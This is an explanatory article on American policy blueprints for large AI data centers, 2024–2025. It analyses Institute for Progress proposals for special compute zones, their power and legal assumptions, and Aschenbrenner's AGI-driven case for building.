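# Think-tank blueprints for US AI infrastructure and their assumptions about AGI

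## Background: AI data centers, federal permits and the papers at issue

A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses many computers and the power and cooling equipment they need. Data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) differ from the older kind mainly in their chips and in how much electricity those chips draw. Between June 2024 and December 2025, American authors, most of them at research institutes, published plans for building far larger AI data centers in the United States. Presidents Joe Biden and Donald Trump also signed orders on the subject, Biden in January 2025 and Trump in July.

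Some of these papers forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a few years. Definitions of AGI vary, but most describe an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as people. Other papers made no such forecast and based their dates on growth in computing or in electricity demand. Readers often did not distinguish between the two groups. ChinaTalk's *Energy*, an interview with two authors from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, opens by presenting their series as a guide to having AGI "invented in the USA". The Institute's own overview, *Compute in America* (2024), refers only to "broadly capable AI systems" and the growth in computation behind them.

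Two questions remain about the papers as a whole. What beliefs about AGI did they rest on, and which of their recommendations did the government adopt? For the first question, it helps to distinguish a short timeline from a trend-based deadline. A short timeline is the belief that AGI or something like it will probably arrive within about five years of the paper's date. A trend-based deadline is a date projected from growth in computing or chip supply, without any claim about AGI.

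American data centers of all kinds used about 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, or 4.4 percent of the national total, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). An earlier edition cited projections of up to 12 percent by 2028. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) expect the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion in 2026.

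### Training clusters and why they grew

Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting it as they go. Inference is running the finished model to answer users. Both use specialized chips called accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs.

A training run spreads one job over thousands of accelerators that exchange results at regular intervals, so a delay in one part of the network holds up the rest. The linked chips form a cluster, which can occupy one building or several. Google trained Gemini Ultra on 55,000 TPUs in more than one data center.

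OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on 25,000 GPUs drawing around 30 megawatts, about as much power as 25,000 American households use. Press reports in 2024 said Microsoft and OpenAI might build a single supercomputer needing as much as 5 gigawatts, as early as 2028. A gigawatt is a thousand megawatts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. *How to Build the Future of AI in the United States*, by Tim Fist and Arnab Datta of the Institute for Progress, puts the increase at more than 150 times.

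Developers have found that AI models improve fairly predictably as the computation used to train them rises, and for about fifteen years they have increased the computation used for leading models roughly fivefold each year. To get more computation, a developer can run its cluster for longer, waste less of each chip's capacity, or build a more powerful cluster, which in practice means buying better chips and many more of them.

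The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 shows how far the first two options can go. By Fist and Datta's figures, GPT-4 took about 70 times the training computation of GPT-3, but its cluster had only about six times the peak speed. OpenAI made up most of the difference by training for 95 days instead of 15 and by getting 33 percent of the chips' theoretical output, up from 20 percent. Together, these two changes account for a little over a tenfold increase. Neither can continue for long, since no cluster can exceed 100 percent of its theoretical output, and rivals with newer chips will overtake a company that trains for years. The remaining option is a larger cluster. Chips do become more efficient, but spending on them has grown faster, so total power use has risen.

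The same reasoning, carried forward to 2030, is how Fist and Datta arrived at clusters of 5 gigawatts.

### Where training happens, and where inference happens

Training and inference need different kinds of sites. A training cluster needs a lot of power at one site or a few well-connected sites, but it doesn't serve customers, so it can be built almost anywhere. Fist called training "location agnostic" in a Lawfare podcast (Frazier, Fist and colleagues, 2025, *Tim Fist and Arnab Datta on the Race to Build AI Infrastructure*). Inference needs fast connections to customers, so it tends to be located near cities and the main fiber-optic routes. It can also use older chips and needs only tens of them at a time, while training needs tens of thousands.

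Inference is still a large share of the total. Google reported that it made up about 60 percent of the company's AI computing in 2019, 2020 and 2021. The Institute expected a roughly even split between training and inference across the industry, but stressed that this was very uncertain.

The point about location matters most for policy. If a training cluster can go wherever there is power, it can go to the Gulf states, Brazil or a disused coal site in the American West. Most of the blueprints try to influence that choice. The federal orders differ in how closely they follow the distinction between training and inference. Biden's order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), concentrated on "frontier" data centers, those able to develop a model near the state of the art. Trump's July 2025 order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center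 Infrastructure* (2025), covered any facility that adds more than 100 megawatts of demand for AI, including inference.

### Firm power and power behind the meter

Electricity is a small part of what an AI data center costs. The Institute for Progress' *Special Compute Zones*, the last paper in the series, puts the capital cost at about $45,000 for each Nvidia H100 chip, or $11,250 a year over a four-year working life. Electricity to run the chip costs around 5 percent of that annual figure. Fist gave a figure nearer 10 percent in the podcast, which does not change the argument. An operator who switches off at night saves little and leaves expensive equipment idle.

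Operators therefore want firm power, meaning electricity available at every hour. Gas, nuclear and geothermal plants supply it. Wind and solar need a lot of storage to do so, and Datta said in March 2025 that storage was not yet sufficient.

A new transmission line takes ten years on average, mostly because each jurisdiction along the route has to approve it. By the mid-2020s, American companies were building only about 500 miles of line a year, down from 4,000 in 2013. Some companies have responded to these delays by producing their own power on site, a practice called "behind the meter" because the power is generated on the customer's side of the utility's meter. Elon Musk's company xAI started up a data center in Tennessee with about 14 modular gas turbines. On-site power can also run into legal trouble. Some states regulate a company as a utility once it generates enough electricity for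 itself, and opponents of Amazon's plan to draw on a Pennsylvania nuclear plant argued that it would raise costs for everyone else on the grid.

### What the federal government can do

A company that builds a data center on private land with private money deals mostly with state and local officials and its utility, although federal air and water rules can still apply. The federal government has no general power to approve or refuse the project, but it can help in several ways.

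The first is land. The Departments of Defense and Energy hold large sites that they can lease, and the Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of the public land in the West, can lease about 245 million acres for geothermal energy. Local authorities have less say over what happens on federal land.

Building on federal land also triggers the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), the 1970 law that requires agencies to study the environmental effects of a "major federal action" before they take it. The U.S. Code defines such an action as one under "substantial Federal control and responsibility" and excludes private projects with little or no federal money or involvement, so the law doesn't cover a purely private data center. But a lease of federal land is the agency's own action, and a federal loan can count as one too. Fist said that on federal land NEPA "basically automatically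 applies". Land and finance, which Washington can offer developers most readily, are therefore also the kinds of help most likely to trigger the review developers want to avoid. How much federal money triggers a review is debatable, and the July 2025 order told agencies to presume that less than half of a project's cost is not enough.

The most thorough form of environmental review is a full environmental impact statement. Agencies use a shorter environmental assessment to find out whether they need one. Actions covered by a categorical exclusion need neither. The U.S. Code describes a categorical exclusion as a category of actions that an agency has found normally has no significant effect on the environment. Since 2023, agencies have been able to adopt one another's exclusions.

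Datta used nuclear loans to show why exclusions matter to people who finance power plants. The Energy Department's Loan Programs Office can lend to a new nuclear project but cannot release any money until the NEPA review ends, and for a reactor that review depends on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own lengthy approval. Meanwhile, the developer has to order parts and test the soil with its own money. Datta wanted an exclusion that would let the office pay out part of the loan early, for work that does no environmental harm.

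An exclusion from NEPA does not exempt a project from other laws. The law firm Holland & Hart, in *Permitting the AI Buildout*, cautions that data centers with a federal connection still need historic-preservation review even where an agency drops its NEPA procedures. The NEPA rules changed while the blueprints were coming out. According to the Compute Law Blog, the White House council that wrote the government-wide regulations withdrew them, leaving each agency to write its own, and the Supreme Court narrowed the range of effects that agencies must study. The withdrawn regulations included some that Fist and Datta cited in early 2025.

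Federal support can come as loans, loan guarantees, grants or promises to buy power. The Loan Programs Office can finance new technology and the conversion of old energy sites such as closed coal plants, which already have a grid connection.

A more forceful tool is the Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War law that lets the president steer industry for national defense. Two parts of it come up in the blueprints. Title I lets the government require suppliers to fill certain orders first, so a maker of gas turbines or transformers would have to fill a data center's order before its other commercial ones. Title III lets the government lend, buy and invest to expand production. Fist acknowledged that using the Act is often controversial, and his case depends on treating privately owned AI data centers as a defense need.

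A president starts any of this through executive orders, which are written instructions to federal agencies. An order has to work within existing laws and with money Congress has already granted, and the July 2025 order includes a clause making it "subject to the availability of appropriations". Orders can also be short-lived. Trump revoked Biden's infrastructure order 190 days after Biden signed it.

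### Who writes a blueprint

"Policy blueprint" is a loose name for a paper that gives officials a list of actions to take, ideally with the agency and legal power for each. *Special Compute Zones* is a good example. Fist and Datta addressed it to the new Trump administration and built it around five executive actions, including appointing an "AI data center czar" and using the DPA. Its main proposal is to create regions where the government would speed up the construction of very large clusters in return for better security.

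Many of these papers came from independent institutes, including the Institute for Progress and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), both in Washington, and RAND, headquartered in Santa Monica, California. The Foundation for American Innovation, American Compass, the Institute for Progress and the New American Industrial Alliance Foundation jointly published the *Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook*, which has an introduction titled "America's Techno-Industrial Crossroads" and a chapter on compute zones.

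Several influential texts came from outside think tanks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long series of essays under his own name. Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to it every year. Companies also write blueprints, and their recommendations tend to align with what they sell. Groq, which designs inference chips, subtitled *Advancing the American AI Stack* (2025) a "policy blueprint" for American inference infrastructure. Armada, which sells modular data centers, described their advantages in *U.S. AI Dominance* (2025) and proposed its own "CORE Zones."

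### Main papers and orders, June 2024 to December 2025

- **June 2024:** Aschenbrenner publishes *Situational Awareness*.
- **June 10, 2024:** The Institute for Progress announces its *Compute in America* series.
- **June 20, 2024:** Brian Potter opens the series with *How to Build an AI Data Center* (2024).
- **About October 2024:** Fist and Datta publish the second part, on 5-gigawatt clusters.
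- **October 24, 2024:** Biden issues National Security Memorandum 25, on AI and national security.
- **November 2024:** The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission sends Congress an annual report with a recommendation on AGI.
- **January 2025:** OpenAI publishes its *Economic Blueprint*.
- **January 14, 2025:** Biden signs Executive Order 14141, on AI infrastructure.
- **January 23, 2025:** Trump signs Executive Order 14179, three days after revoking Biden's general AI order of 2023.
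- **January 2025:** RAND publishes its forecast of AI's power requirements.
- **By early March 2025:** Fist and Datta publish *Special Compute Zones*.
- **March 2025:** The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) publishes its study of data center power demand.
- **July 23, 2025:** The White House releases *America's AI Action Plan*, and Trump signs Executive Order 14318, on data center permits.
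- **July 29, 2025:** CNAS (2025) releases Janet Egan's *Global Compute and National Security*.
- **December 2025:** Groq publishes its blueprint for inference.
- **December 11, 2025:** Trump signs Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

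## The case from computing trends: the Institute for Progress and special compute zones

Fist and Datta made their case in two papers. In the first, published by the Institute for Progress in October 2024, they explained why they expected the largest AI clusters to need about 5 gigawatts by 2030 and why they doubted that the United States could power them. In the second, the institute's early 2025 playbook, they proposed special compute zones as the remedy. Their argument starts from growth in computing and doesn't depend on when, or whether, AGI arrives. The arithmetic supports its central step, from growing computation to much larger clusters, but the 5-gigawatt figure and the comparison with American power supply are weaker.

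### From fivefold growth to larger clusters

Fist and Datta attribute the fivefold yearly growth in training computation mainly to two causes. Each year, chips delivered about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, and developers spent two to three times as much on them. Together, these account for a factor of 3 to 4.5. The rest comes from less precise arithmetic and better software, which get more work out of the same chips.

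Algorithms also improved, so each year a developer needed only about a third as much computation as the year before to train a model to a given standard. This need not reduce demand for chips, because a better algorithm can also produce a better model from the same computation. Fist and Datta expected companies to keep wanting both better algorithms and more computation.

A shortage of text could also end the trend. If past growth continued, the largest training runs of 2030 would need about 400 trillion words, and forecasters expected only about 375 trillion words of public text to exist by then. Fist and Datta responded that developers also train on images, audio and video, and increasingly on data that AI systems generate. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, surpassed humans at chess, shogi and Go by playing only against itself. The comparison is limited because most written work has no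 clear measure of success like winning a board game. Fist and Datta took OpenAI's o1, a model built to reason through problems, as a sign that a similar approach could work for language.

Suppose, then, that training computation keeps growing fivefold a year. A developer can absorb some of the growth without a larger cluster, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, by using its chips better or running them longer. Fist and Datta worked out how far that could go:

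1. The best developers were getting about 40 percent of their chips' theoretical speed. Perfect use, which nobody can reach in practice, would yield 2.5 times as much computation from the same cluster.
2. A run can usefully last about 14 months, or 4.4 times as long as GPT-4's. Beyond that, chips and algorithms improve so quickly that the developer would have done better to wait and start later.
3. The two savings multiply to 11.
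4. At fivefold growth a year, an 11-fold saving covers about 18 months, because 5 to the power of 1.5 is 11.2.
5. After that, further growth needs a faster cluster.

The arithmetic is correct, and the assumptions favor skeptics of the conclusion. Training computation that grows fivefold each year increases 3,125-fold over five years. Even a developer that achieved the full 11-fold saving would need a cluster about 280 times as fast.

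Fist and Datta estimated that models released in 2026 could need upwards of 100,000 GPUs and models released in 2030 more than a million. Training computation would grow 625-fold over those four years while the number of chips grew tenfold, so better chips and longer, more efficient runs would have to make up a factor of about 62. If chips improve by 1.5 times a year, they contribute a factor of 5. The runs would have to contribute the remaining factor of 12, which is slightly more than the entire saving that Fist and Datta described as an upper limit. Individual chips may improve faster than 1.5 times a year, because that figure measures computation per dollar and newer chips also cost more. Still, a million chips looks like a low estimate on Fist and Datta's own premises.

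The calculation can't show that the trend will continue. For it to continue, spending on hardware would have to keep doubling or tripling every year, which would multiply it by 32 to 243 over five years. Fist and Datta could cite fifteen years of steady growth and companies that were already raising the money. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, had raised $7.5 billion in debt in one deal, and by early 2025 OpenAI and SoftBank had announced a plan to invest $500 billion within four years.

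### Where 5 gigawatts comes from

Fist and Datta took the 5-gigawatt figure not from that derivation but from the reported plans of American companies, chiefly the supercomputer that Microsoft and OpenAI were said to be considering for 2028. They then wrote that such plans matched what the trend would require, and estimated that the largest clusters in 2030 would have about a million accelerators and draw around 5 gigawatts.

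Their own appendix gives a way to test that. A server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs draws at most 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per GPU. Fist and Datta assumed an average load of 80 percent, or 1,020 watts, and multiplied by 1.3 to allow for cooling and other losses in the building. That comes to about 1,330 watts per GPU, or about 1.3 gigawatts for a million GPUs. Other figures in the two papers lead to similar results.

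| Basis | Power per chip, with overhead | One million chips |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's cluster: 25,000 GPUs, 30 megawatts | 1.2 kW | 1.2 GW |
| H100 servers at 80 percent load | 1.3 kW | 1.3 GW |
| H100 servers at full load | 1.7 kW | 1.7 GW |
| Nvidia's newer B200, scaled up from the H100 by chip wattage, at full load | 2.4 kW | 2.4 GW |
| Fist and Datta's 2030 cluster | 5 kW | 5 GW |

The notes don't resolve the difference. The appendix applies its per-chip figures only to the world's total stock of AI chips, not to a single cluster. The paper cites a social media post by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, for the statement that planned clusters would draw "several gigawatts".

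Rising power per chip could close the gap. The H100 draws 700 watts at its peak and the B200 draws 1,000. If each of the next two generations raised power by the same proportion, and the rest of the server kept pace, a million chips would need about 4.8 gigawatts. Using several million chips, as in the previous calculation, could also close the gap. Either route makes 5 gigawatts by 2030 possible, but Fist and Datta argue for neither, and the figure comes from a single reported corporate plan.

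The discrepancy matters because the playbook made 5 gigawatts the minimum size for clusters in special compute zones. Fist and Datta described that as about 50 times the size of the largest cluster then in existence. A million-chip cluster at 1.3 gigawatts would fall well short of the minimum, even though it would be some 13 times larger than any cluster then running.

### Global demand and American supply

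The most quoted number in the series is a forecast that AI data centers worldwide could need 130 gigawatts more power by 2030, up from around 10 gigawatts in 2024. Fist and Datta started with an estimate that manufacturers made 4.8 million AI accelerators in 2023. They assumed that output would grow 50 percent a year, in line with a forecast by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of these chips. They also assumed that owners would retire a quarter of their chips each year. They then multiplied the number of chips by the power each one needs.

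The paper forecasts production of around 40 million chips a year by 2030, but this appears to be an error, because 4.8 million growing by half each year reaches 82 million. Correcting it would raise the chip count, so the error isn't evidence that the forecast is inflated.

A better reason for caution is that 130 gigawatts is the highest of five estimates. It falls to 105 if data centers waste less power on cooling. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows chips and data centers, has figures that put growth at 90 gigawatts by 2028, or 78 with the same savings. Goldman Sachs expected about 20 gigawatts by 2030. Fist and Datta reported all five and said that forecasts varied greatly, but the playbook kept only the 130 and compared it to adding another Japan to the world's power consumption.

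They compared this with American generation, which they expected to grow by only 30 gigawatts. The demand figure is global, so the 100-gigawatt difference isn't an American shortfall. Other countries would host many data centers in any case, especially for inference.

It is fairer to ask whether the United States could host most of the training. Fist and Datta assume an even split between training and inference, so training would take 65 of the 130 gigawatts. If every new American gigawatt went to training, the country could host a little under half of the world's growth in training. If total growth were 105 gigawatts, it could host more than half, and at the Goldman Sachs figure American growth would cover AI demand everywhere. Fist and Datta sensibly replied that AI would never get all 30 gigawatts, because electric vehicles and factories need power too and most new American capacity is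 wind and solar. The conclusion that most training might have to happen abroad therefore depends on a high demand forecast and on how much of the new supply other users take.

Fist and Datta took the supply figure from the U.S. Energy Information Administration's 2021 outlook, which came out before the boom in AI data centers. Forecasters expect companies to build about as much generation as customers will need, so a low number from 2021 partly reflects low expectations of demand. The paper also gives the range of demand as 60 to 330 percent of American supply growth, but 20 to 130 gigawatts of demand divided by 30 gigawatts of growth is 67 to 433 percent.

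The paper's evidence about the grid is more convincing than this comparison. Almost 12,000 projects were waiting for a grid connection, with 1,570 gigawatts of generating capacity, more than all existing American power plants combined. More than 70 percent of such projects drop out, many because of long waits and the price of new transmission, and waiting times have doubled since 2005. *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, a short version of the proposal on rebuilding.tech, gives the same figures. Utilities were also waiting one to two years for transformers. Investors were evidently willing to propose new plants, but connecting them caused delays. A company that wants a gigawatt at one site by a certain date has good reason to worry about these delays, whatever the national total turns out to be.

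### What firm power is worth

Fist and Datta wanted firm power mainly because electricity is a small share of the cost, which they put at 5 percent. Their calculation is in a note to the Institute for Progress playbook. They took an H100's 700 watts, assumed 80 percent use, added a quarter for overhead and charged 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, which comes to $552 a year per chip.

That calculation leaves out the rest of the server. With the earlier paper's figures of 1,020 watts and an overhead of 1.3, the electricity bill is about $1,045, or 9 percent, which probably explains why Fist said 10 percent in the podcast. In both versions, capital costs far more than electricity, at about $1.28 per chip for every hour of the year compared with 6 to 12 cents. A company that paid twice the usual price for reliable power would add less than a tenth to its costs. A company that ran its chips only during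 eight hours of sunshine a day would need three times as many to do the same work.

Fist and Datta then looked for firm power that a company could have by 2030. Gas is the quickest, since a combined-cycle plant can take as little as three years to build. They reported, however, that GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, had sold out beyond 2030. Their evidence included a social media post and interviews with two industry experts. Gas also carries a financial risk particular to AI. Chips last about four years, but a gas plant can take close to twenty to pay for itself, so its owner will replace the chips several times and may find cheaper power elsewhere each time. American coal plants with 35 gigawatts of capacity were due to close by the end of 2029. Keeping them open would help, but they pollute heavily and could not supply the whole buildout. New large reactors would not be ready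 in time.

The playbook presents enhanced geothermal as the most promising source of power. Engineers drill into hot rock, fracture it, pump cold water down and generate electricity from the hot water that returns. In Fist and Datta's example, one injection well and two production wells generate 10 megawatts, so a 5-gigawatt cluster needs 1,500 wells, or 300 a year for five years. Oil and gas companies drilled far more than that in each of the major American shale regions over the previous five years. Across five regions, they drilled enough wells to support over 130 gigawatts at the same output per well. About 61 percent of oil and gas workers have skills that transfer with little retraining.

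The example shows that rigs and crews would not be the limit, but it assumes that the rock performs as hoped and that somebody pays. In early 2025 Fervo, a leading geothermal company, had a 3.5-megawatt pilot plant and planned to open the first 70 megawatts of a larger plant in 2026. Geothermal plants on Bureau of Land Management land had a combined capacity of about 2.6 gigawatts, roughly half of what one cluster would use. The October paper called next-generation geothermal "a high-risk bet" for companies building over the next few years, a more cautious verdict than the playbook's "clear path" a few months later.

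Fist and Datta wanted the federal government to help finance new kinds of power plants. Lenders avoid these plants because nobody can price risks such as whether the design will work or when a permit will arrive, and a technology company's promise to buy the power doesn't remove those risks. NuScale, the first company to get US approval for a small modular reactor design, had agreed to sell 26 percent of a planned plant's output to a group of Utah utilities. As interest rates and material prices rose, it asked them to take 80 percent at a price about 50 percent higher. They refused, and the project ended. Fist and Datta concluded that technology companies should invest in such plants directly, as Amazon did when it put $500 million into the reactor company X-energy, and that the government should bear the risk that its own permitting creates.

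### Five actions for the president

Biden's January 2025 order had already opened federal land to AI data centers. Fist and Datta thought the order lacked a real plan for permits and scarce equipment, required clean power despite the near-term need for gas, and set security rules that were too weak. They asked Trump for a new order with five actions, some of which resemble steps the government took later.

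The first was an "AI data center czar" to coordinate the agencies. Fist and Datta wanted someone who knew government, energy and private business, and compared the scale of the project to the Apollo program and the interstate highways.

Second, agencies would review federal land and property for possible zone sites, listing underused parcels, old energy sites that could qualify for loans, and land already disturbed by development, where shorter environmental reviews often apply. The model site was Hanford in Washington state, which once made plutonium for nuclear weapons and now houses a working nuclear plant. Amazon and X-energy reportedly planned small reactors there. Fist and Datta also suggested acquiring land under the Atomic Energy Act, but noted that the purchase must serve the Act's purposes. Those mostly concern nuclear materials and facilities, so a gas-powered data center would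 be hard to justify under the Act.

The third action was to use the Defense Production Act. Under Title I the government would give priority to orders for gas turbines, transformers and switchgear, and could extend it to inputs such as the silicon steel in transformer cores. In a 2025 talk on the Institute for Progress series, Datta presented priority for turbines as one way to get secure 5-gigawatt clusters in three to five years. Until manufacturers expand, though, giving some orders priority makes other buyers, such as utilities or factories, wait longer. Under Title III the government would lend to energy projects, with lighter permitting and security conditions attached.

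The fourth action was to create new categorical exclusions, chiefly the one Datta wanted for early loan payments. It is the most modest of the five actions and has the clearest precedent. Fist and Datta noted that the Agriculture and Interior departments already excluded routine financial transactions that involve no physical work. They also cited a 2014 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, which found that full impact statements had taken an average of 4.6 years in 2012, while the Energy Department typically handled a categorical exclusion in one or two days.

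The fifth was a set of programs to protect AI data centers from spies and saboteurs. Companies would have to accept these protections to receive the rest.

### Power in exchange for security

A thief would mainly want an AI company's trained model. Training is very expensive, but anyone who copies the finished model can run it for comparatively little. Fist and Datta listed recent cases of hacking and alleged theft. In early 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology. In 2024 prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets for two Chinese companies. A Chinese group also took a cryptographic key from Microsoft and used it to read the email of senior American officials.

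Fist and Datta measured protection on a scale from a RAND study of AI model security, published in May 2024. Security level 1, or SL1, should stop amateurs with up to $1,000 to spend. SL5 might stop the most capable state institutions when they spend up to a billion dollars on a single operation. SL4, one level below, is meant to withstand those institutions' routine operations. Fist and Datta proposed SL4 as an ambitious but attainable goal for the next generation of clusters, with plans to go further. Companies had no suitable existing system to copy. Amazon runs a cloud for the CIA that is cut off from the internet, but Fist and Datta thought it highly unlikely that Amazon had designed it to train large AI models across thousands of chips.

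The authors argue that a market failure discourages companies from protecting their models voluntarily, despite their value. First, if a rival government steals a model and uses it for weapons or cyberattacks, most of the harm falls on the public rather than the company. Second, companies are racing one another, so one that spends money and months on security falls behind those that don't. Each company may prefer that all of them be secure but still decline to go first.

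The Institute for Progress playbook proposes that the government offer faster permits and help with financing to AI companies that accept security requirements. These companies wanted quicker access to power more than anything else from Washington, so accepting the requirements would help them move faster. The CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes American chip factories, set similar conditions. Companies that took its money had to limit expansion in China and show how they would protect their designs, and the Commerce Department can reclaim the money if they break the terms.

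The government would also contribute expertise. The National Security Agency and others would stage test attacks on the data centers to find weaknesses. Intelligence officers would warn operators of threats, agencies would screen staff and track equipment shipments, and the national laboratories would research better protection for chips.

The bargain is attractive, but it depends on federal help being worth more to a company than the security measures cost. A developer that finds private land and buys its own turbines, as xAI did in Tennessee, needs little from Washington and would owe nothing in return. Companies in the greatest hurry may be the most likely to do this. Fist and Datta had a partial answer for companies tempted to build abroad, since American export controls limited how many advanced chips many foreign data centers could receive. Those controls don't restrict a company that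 builds in the United States outside a zone.

The terms are also vague. The October paper's target is SL4, while the playbook's is enough security to stop "the most sophisticated attackers." The playbook lists seven existing federal standards, most of which protect sensitive government data or software. Fist and Datta admitted that these standards don't add up to a complete defense for AI data centers. They didn't say who would certify a cluster, or whether certification must come before permits. Requiring security before permits would slow construction, but requiring it later would leave the government with less leverage.

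### "Without regard to the limitations of existing law"

The most contested part of the plan is a legal theory about Title III. The Act's definition of national defense includes energy production, and Title III lets the president support it with loans, which agencies may make "without regard to the limitations of existing law". Fist and Datta argued that these words probably allow an agency to skip procedures such as NEPA review, which loans normally require, and might also override state environmental rules and local zoning.

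They took the theory from *Progressive Preemption* (Dodge, Michaels and colleagues, 2022), a paper for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. The paper aimed to speed up clean energy and also to override Delaware corporate law and restrictions on union organizing. In its legal appendix, Joel Dodge, a lawyer, argued that courts have often read similar phrases, such as "notwithstanding any other provision of law", as overriding all other statutes. He also argued that the general wording in Title III of the Defense Production Act should reach further than other parts of the act, where Congress named the particular laws that officials could disregard. He noted that the clause on loan guarantees covered only contract law until Congress broadened it in 2009. He also cited a 1950 Senate debate on a companion law, in which Senator Estes Kefauver described such language as usual for emergency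 powers and said that it should spare officials from other statutes.

The appendix also cites cases in which similar clauses defeated environmental lawsuits. A federal appeals court used one to protect the World War II memorial on the National Mall, and another did so for a bridge in the Everglades that opponents had challenged under NEPA and the Endangered Species Act.

Those cases help less than they seem to, because in each one Congress had ordered a specific project to go ahead, and it has not ordered anyone to build an AI data center. Dodge and colleagues themselves reported that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has said that courts don't always read such clauses literally. When it let a canal project proceed without environmental lawsuits, it described the clause as applying to laws that would delay a project against an express direction from Congress.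 The appendix's main precedent on state law, a 1957 case about whether the government or other creditors of a bankrupt manganese mine should be paid first, has little to do with pollution rules.

Practice also counts against the theory. Fist and Datta conceded that every Defense Production Act project so far had needed a NEPA review and that federal regulations required one. *The Permitting EOs, Vol. 2*, a Foundation for American Innovation commentary on Trump's January 2025 declaration of an energy emergency, explained that agencies had mostly used the clause to get around procurement and contracting rules. No court had tested the clause on environmental law, and courts generally say that Congress must be very clear when it wants to set environmental requirements aside. The commentary called the outcome "anyone's guess", a doubt that is more telling because it came from people who want faster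 permits. An earlier post on the same site, *So You Want to Ignore an Environmental Law* (2025), assumed that a crash government program for AI would trigger NEPA and many other environmental laws, and surveyed the exemptions those laws already contain.

Even if the clause is read generously, Title III has its own limits, which the playbook doesn't discuss. *Expansion of Productive Capacity and Supply* (2023), part of the U.S. Code, allows loans only if Congress has provided the budget for them in advance and capped the total. If the loans for any one shortage would exceed $50 million, the president must notify two congressional committees and wait 30 days, unless there is a national emergency or he finds that the loan would avert a severe threat to defense. The government may also lend only where private lenders won't do so on reasonable terms. That last condition is a problem for a plan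 about AI data centers, because Fist and Datta described the big technology companies as rich enough to finance power plants themselves. The loans would have to go to riskier borrowers, such as companies with new reactor or geothermal designs.

Fist and Datta listed other legal routes in case the clause proved too weak. The Endangered Species Act exempts projects that the defense secretary finds necessary for national security. NEPA regulations allowed special arrangements in emergencies, which the Defense Department had used during the Gulf War. They also let agencies keep reviews of classified projects secret, which Fist and Datta cited as an advantage because secrecy would make it harder for opponents to sue. The White House council soon withdrew the government-wide regulations that contained both NEPA provisions.

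In 2026 the courts took up the Act's power over state law in a dispute about oil. On March 3 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that an order under the Defense Production Act overrides contrary state law. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *New DOJ OLC Opinion Authorizes Broad Use of the Defense Production Act* (2026), a law firm's commentary, the reasoning could also apply to other state obstacles to energy production. Ten days later the Energy Department ordered Sable Offshore, a Houston company, to restart a California pipeline that state regulators had kept closed after a 2015 spill. In *Trump Wields Defense Production Act to Promote Fossil Fuels*, Dodge and Tucker (2026) objected to this use of the Act. Both had worked on the 2022 paper, and they still wanted the government to use the Act for a wider range of energy.

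California sued, and on August 19 Judge Stephen Wilson refused to block the restart and accepted the administration's broad view of the Act. Goldberg (2026), in *Feds Gain Ground In Energy Permit Turf War With States*, expected the ruling to encourage similar orders but not to settle the dispute. The ruling strengthens Fist and Datta's theory about state and local law more than their argument about NEPA, a federal statute. The California Attorney General's *Complaint, State of California v. Wright* quotes the government's justification, which refers to services and facilities that "promote the national defense". That wording comes from Title I, while the "without regard" clause is in Title III.

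## The case from near-term AGI: building as a national race

Fist and Datta's case for special compute zones did not depend on when AGI would arrive, but other writers started from the date. They reasoned that if AGI is only a few years off, and the country with the most computing power will gain a lasting advantage from it, then the United States must secure sites and electricity now, because both take years to obtain. Leopold Aschenbrenner made this argument at the greatest length. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, took shorter versions to Congress and the incoming Trump administration.

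### Why Aschenbrenner expected AGI by 2027

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He expected superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, by the end of the decade.

He got to 2027 by extending trends. The computation used to train models was growing a little over threefold a year, and better algorithms added about as much again. Together they make a roughly tenfold gain each year, or 10,000-fold over four years. He also counted on what he called "unhobbling", the changes that turn a chatbot into an agent that can carry out tasks by itself. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, four years later, to a smart high-school student, and expected another jump of that size by 2027.

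The growth rates are the best-supported part of Aschenbrenner's argument. Fist and Datta assumed faster growth in computation than he did, and about the same progress in algorithms, but they did not forecast AGI. The difference is that Aschenbrenner also compared models with schoolchildren. Growth in computation is good evidence that models will improve a lot, but predicting that the next jump will reach AGI also requires a judgment about how abilities scale.

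Aschenbrenner thought progress would then speed up, because hundreds of millions of copies of an AGI could do AI research and compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. In a later chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he wrote of superintelligence that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't." His example was the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 troops. He argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, perhaps even enough to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them.

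The Gulf War illustrates the value of a lead of decades, but it isn't evidence that AI would turn a two-year lead into one that long. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that the limits of science and practical frictions could slow progress, though he thought much smaller advances would still be enough.

### Ten times larger every two years

In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, the chapter on infrastructure, Aschenbrenner estimated the chips, money and power that growth in training computation would require. He started from GPT-4's cluster and multiplied its computation by ten every two years. He measured chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would do the same work, and called the results back-of-the-envelope figures.

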